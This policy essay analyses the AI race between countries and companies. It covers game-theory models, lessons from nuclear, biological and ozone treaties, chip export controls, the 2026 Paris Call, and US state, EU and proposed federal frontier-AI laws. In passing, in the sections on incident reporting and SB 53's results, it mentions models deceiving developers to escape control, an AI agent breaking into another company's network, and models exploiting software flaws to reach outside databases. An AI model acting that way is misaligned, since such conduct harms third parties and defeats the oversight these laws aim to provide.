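Winning a technological race can protect a country from some dangers but not others. A government that is first to find flaws in widely used software can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them, so even a short lead may be valuable. Superiority might also deter an attack. But a lead gives no protection from a leaked method for making a pathogen, or from an AI system that its own developers cannot control. Abiri argues that racing would spread such dangers and leave too little time to build defences.

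A country with a lasting lead can spend a few months on safety work without losing it, and a country whose rivals would soon catch up anyway gains little by deregulating. The case for deregulation is strongest when a few months decide the winner and the winner stays ahead for good. Some people expect this of AGI, so Abiri's evidence about ordinary chatbots does not settle the matter. But in that case, the winner would be deploying its most powerful system with the least time to test it.

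### When safer technology speeds up the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gains *A* and the other gains *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss *c* from the extra danger.

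If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this exceeds *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. If *c* is larger, it is stable for both to hold back, but also for both to accelerate.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth 24, before accounting for the danger.

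| What a country expects | Danger costs 30 | Danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 54 | 64 |
| It holds back alone | 6 | 16 |
| Both accelerate | 30 | 40 |

When the danger carries a loss of 30, two countries that trust each other hold back and expect 60 each. If safety research reduces the loss to 20, each gains by accelerating, and both end up with 40. Abraham and colleagues do not model safety research, but their inequality implies that it can start a race by making countries less afraid of one.

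Trust also matters a great deal when the danger carries a loss of 30. A country that holds back gains 6 if its rival does the same but loses 24 if the rival accelerates, so it needs to be at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study safety gains more directly in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Suppose the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster and the powerful one 20%, and the states choose the weaker one. If research reduces the risk of the powerful version to 15%, they may switch to it, which would triple the risk of each deployment. If research reduces that risk to 3%, switching would make them safer.

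Small safety gains are therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who have so far avoided using the most dangerous version of a technology. Bitter enemies may already be using that version, so making it safer reduces the risk. The more cautious rivals would benefit from agreeing on a limit to deployment before they share a safety breakthrough.

### Three treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and are entitled to receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Bomb material comes from reactors and enrichment plants, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure and count it. Giving up the bomb may leave a country that fears attack much less secure, though an ally's protection can partly make up for this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15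 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

Nuclear inspectors missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme in the 1980s because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, but the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection did not stop North Korea, because nobody was willing or able to impose a penalty that outweighed the value of the bomb.

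The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a dangerous sample fits in a freezer. The United States gave up little by signing, because President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and nuclear weapons made biological ones seem unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. Other governments had suspected a weapons accident, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the laboratory.

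The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was cheaper to comply with, and compliance was easier to check. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they expected to be able to sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund later paid their additional costs.

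The protocol also made staying out expensive. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, later stopped selling to them, and restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. For example, if giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost it 40, it does better to join once members account for more than a quarter of that trade. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually did.

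Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

An agreement to limit frontier AI would be closer to nuclear arms control than to the Montreal Protocol, because the technology is valuable and has no obvious substitute. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, since they use enormous amounts of electricity and need chips that few factories can make. But a finished model fits on a few disks, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a developer needs. A treaty could therefore limit very large training runs more easily than it could ban dangerous research.

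Even when inspectors can check a limit, competitors may shift their efforts to something it doesn't cover. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and then fitted more warheads to each missile. Developers under a limit on chips would similarly try to get more out of each chip.

### Chip controls as leverage and as provocation

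The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The supply chain depends on so few companies that the United States and its allies have leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips.

The Montreal Protocol rewarded countries that joined by restoring their access to the market. The chip controls of 2022 gave China no way to obtain the chips by accepting inspections or limits on dangerous AI. The controls may slow a rival, but they give it no reason to be careful. A conditional offer, such as supplying chips to data centres that admit inspectors, could provide one. This leverage would last only until China could make enough good chips itself.

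The controls also encourage China to reach that point sooner. Abiri describes how Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, renting computing power through the cloud and speeding up domestic development. He also cites DeepSeek's low reported training cost as evidence that clever engineering can overcome a shortage of hardware. But that figure leaves out much of the development cost, and DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for him than money. The controls probably slow Chinese developers, though by less than their supporters hope.

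Slowing a rival does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile leaves the risky technology alone, and the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. Controls that keep China a few months behind while making it more hostile could therefore produce the more dangerous kind of laggard. Controls that opened a gap of several years might have the opposite effect, but experience so far gives little reason to expect such a gap.

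### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Governments have so far agreed more easily on declarations than on limits. According to Abiri, the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was to meet again. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further. Its signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

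The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed ten companies and six governments as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), and said that others could still join. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed too. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

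The Call has no inspectors, like the Biological Weapons Convention, and is not even a binding treaty. Developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Canadian text names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Dutch text adds verification, but neither explains who would verify what. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked effective enforcement. Common testing methods would still be useful, because a later treaty could not enforce a limit that its members measured in different ways.

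Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide, independently overseen framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks. He cannot impose these measures, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

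Countries can negotiate an agreement within a year. They negotiated the Montreal Protocol between December 1986 and September 1987, although they could build on a 1985 convention and had strong support from the United States, the largest producer of CFCs. An AI framework would need similar support from both the United States and China. Reporting near misses would be a smaller commitment for them than limiting training, and it could help bring about such a limit. In RAND's model, two countries can hold back together only if both believe that the danger outweighs the prize, and each is more likely to believe this if it has seen the other's accidents as well as its own.

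## What laws for frontier AI developers do to the race between them

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, so the rules that bind developers come from a few American states and the European Union. These laws mostly require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Bills that members of Congress published in December 2026 would go much further, and one could limit how fast a developer's models improve.

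### The laws already passed

- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a report on every new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the Office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.
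- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028.
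- The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

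A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Most leading American developers signed it, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone other duties, but left the duties on frontier models in force. AI Central (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on 7 May to delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because the technical standards were not ready. Those rules concern uses such as hiring and medical devices.

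### Following one's own plan

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and penalizes developers that violate theirs, whereas a safety floor would require the same minimum of every developer. The framework must cover certain topics, including how the company identifies catastrophic capabilities and what it does about them, but the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

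A law that enforces whatever plan each company writes gives them all a reason to write a loose one. A company with a strict plan could lose to any rival whose plan lets it move faster, like the lone careful firm in the two-firm example, and it would also have more ways to break the law. By contrast, a common requirement to be careful would also bind its rivals.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for just under two months when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

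Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on how it worded its own framework, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when such capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A common standard can also be ambiguous, but the company accused of breaking it would not have written it.

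The bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was closer to a minimum safety standard. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's law. The EU's law falls between the two approaches. Developers who sign the code define their own levels of acceptable risk, but the Act also imposes a general duty to reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office can decide that a developer hasn't done enough to meet it.

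Enforcing a company's own safety plan still has some value. Most leading developers had published safety policies before any law required it, but they could have quietly ignored or deleted those policies. Now they have to explain changes publicly, and their rivals can read what they have promised. That could help where each company would be careful if it expected its rivals to be careful too.

### Which companies the laws reach, and what regulators can see

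The state laws reach the leading American developers, most of which have their headquarters in California. The EU's law also reaches foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. The developers these laws miss are mostly newer or foreign competitors. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales can train a model above California's computing threshold without having to write a framework. A 2026 federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have widened this gap. The draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF.

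SB 53's means of detecting violations are weaker than its coverage. California officials receive reports, but the law gives them no power to enter a company and test its models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this a central objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that companies are legally bound by their commitments, but nobody independently verifies that they keep them. The law does protect employees who report dangers, and insiders often know more than an inspector could find out.

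The state laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. FPF notes that a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although the definition also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Companies might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, even though a regulator would want that kind of warning before a catastrophe.

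Europe has a similar problem, because a regulator there can miss a serious event while a company arguably complies with the law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the legal definition may be partly responsible, so these cases don't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

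### Fines compared with the value of a lead

Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the company's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late November. At that rate, OpenAI takes in about $5.7 million an hour and needs less than 11 minutes of revenue to cover California's maximum fine.

The value of being a few months ahead is much harder to estimate. Suppose a three-month lead raises a company's sales by 10% while it lasts, and the company keeps half of the extra revenue as profit. For a company of OpenAI's size, with $50 billion in annual sales, the lead would be worth 0.1 × $50 billion × 0.25 × 0.5 = $625 million.

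| Largest fine | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Share of a $625 million lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | 0.2% |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | 0.5% |
| EU, 3% of about $13 billion (OpenAI's revenue in 2025) | $390 million | 3 days | 62% |
| EU, 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 240% |

The two European figures differ because the Act bases the fine on revenue from the previous financial year. A company whose revenue is growing several-fold a year therefore faces a much smaller fine relative to its current size. Even the $1.5 billion fine would deter the company only if it thought the chance of paying it was above 42%.

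A lead could be worth far more than $625 million. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. If a lead increased that valuation by 1%, the lead would be worth $9 billion, or 9,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Fines for several violations can add up, and a finding that a company broke a safety law could drive away customers or help an injured person sue. A $1 million fine is probably enough to make a company publish a report that costs much less than that to write, but it is far too small to make a company delay a model when its rivals are about to release theirs. The EU's power to order a model off the market is a more serious threat, because such an order would take away the company's lead.

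### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three bills that would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | What happens before release | Limits on growth in capability |
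|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet | No |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs the government's approval | No |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Yes |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July. It placed more duties on larger developers. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that all frontier developers would have had to publish reports on new models and disclose critical incidents. Large ones would also have needed a third party to certify that they followed their chosen framework. Only the very largest would have had a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices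 were adequate, which goes beyond checking a company against its own plan.

The July bill set a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A violation lasting the whole of a three-month lead would therefore cost up to about $90 million, or 14% of the $625 million in the example. The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a suspension would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

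The July version would have replaced some state rules with what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, called a uniform national standard. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

The MONITOR bill, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would license models. Everyone would have to wait for approval, so a careful company would be less exposed to a rival that skipped its tests. But Transformer describes approval as a condition of release, so a company could keep racing by using its best model internally to design the next one while its customers waited. If AI does a growing share of AI research, licensing only release might slow the useful part of the technology more than the dangerous part.

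SAFE AI, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, deals with this by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, and is so far a discussion draft. Jacobs said it was meant to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

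### Limits on the rate of progress

SAFE AI is also the first of these bills to address the speed of the race directly. According to Transformer, the federal evaluation centre could make developers set and keep to limits on how quickly their models improve, or on the resources they put into building them. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Transformer thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

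The rule's effect on the race would depend on who sets the bounds. If each developer set its own, one that chose a strict bound would lose ground to its rivals, as a developer with a strict framework does under SB 53. If the centre insisted on similar bounds for everyone, the rule would work like the common limit in Gan's model and could make the race much less dangerous. A common growth rate would also keep developers in their current order, so the leader could stay ahead without hurrying. A laggard could never catch up legally, which would give it good reason to oppose the rule or evade it.

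Someone would also have to measure the growth. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a technology writer generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica doubts that such a ban would mean much without a clear definition. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, though better algorithms would gradually weaken them.

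Most of SAFE AI would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Transformer calls the wait the bill's biggest problem. If METR's faster trend holds, the length of the tasks that AI agents can do would grow about 18-fold in that time. The delay also gives developers a reason to do their riskiest work before the rules start. A regulator that still had to write its standards and hire evaluators would find a shorter wait difficult, but a simple temporary limit on the largest training runs could perhaps begin sooner.

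Two smaller proposals would help developers slow down, though neither would set a limit itself. A bill that Sen. Schiff and several Republicans and Democrats proposed in July would reduce the antitrust risk of a mutual pledge by protecting companies that coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, as long as they give written notice first. The office of Sen. Schiff (2026) says the bill follows an existing law on sharing information about cyber threats. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, described by the office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. A later limit on growth would need such measurements.

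All these bills must start again in the next Congress if the current one does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. The administration has so far preferred agreements such as its September accord with developers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

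### Who would do the checking

The stronger bills depend on a federal office that can keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a mandatory evaluation constrains developers only as far as the evaluator's staff and tools allow. It suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

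Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology. He is also wary of private testers, because before the financial crisis banks paid the rating agencies that graded their securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation that has long tested how products fail. The Illinois auditors could have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies if developers can freely choose and replace them.

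Government evaluators can also lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted American companies to win the race could then press the centre to approve a model, or to hold one back to punish a company it disliked. Placing evaluators inside companies, as SAFE AI would, makes dangerous work easier to see but does not protect the evaluators from pressure by their superiors.

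### What the laws have done so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due in 2027. The visible results are mostly the frameworks and model reports that the leading developers publish. Outsiders can compare and criticise these, as the Midas Project did.

There is little sign that SB 53 has slowed the race. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, report that AI advanced strikingly in the year after it passed, while models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases. They defend the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view it would be unfair to expect SB 53 to stop a race, although the evidence helps only if legislators act on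 it in time. They think California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Other supporters of regulation want stronger rules sooner. Governor Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The size of the fines and the Anthropic example support these critics on at least one point, which is that a disclosure law cannot be expected to hold back a developer that has decided to go faster.

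Critics who fear that regulation will slow useful work have a stronger case against licensing than against SB 53, since AI companies grew very quickly in SB 53's first year. Under licensing, users would go without a safe model while it waited for approval, and a short-staffed regulator would make them wait longer, as the FDA did before drug companies' fees paid for more reviewers. Lorica accepts short delays for safety testing, but he is unconvinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model in its own research. He points out that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems.

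Businesses also complain about following different rules in different places. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the argument that one national baseline would support innovation better than a patchwork of state laws. The cost of these differences is probably modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, especially as the New York and Illinois laws resemble California's. It would rise if states adopted conflicting standards for the models themselves, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. A strong federal floor would reduce the pressure on states to adopt such standards, even if it left them free to go further.
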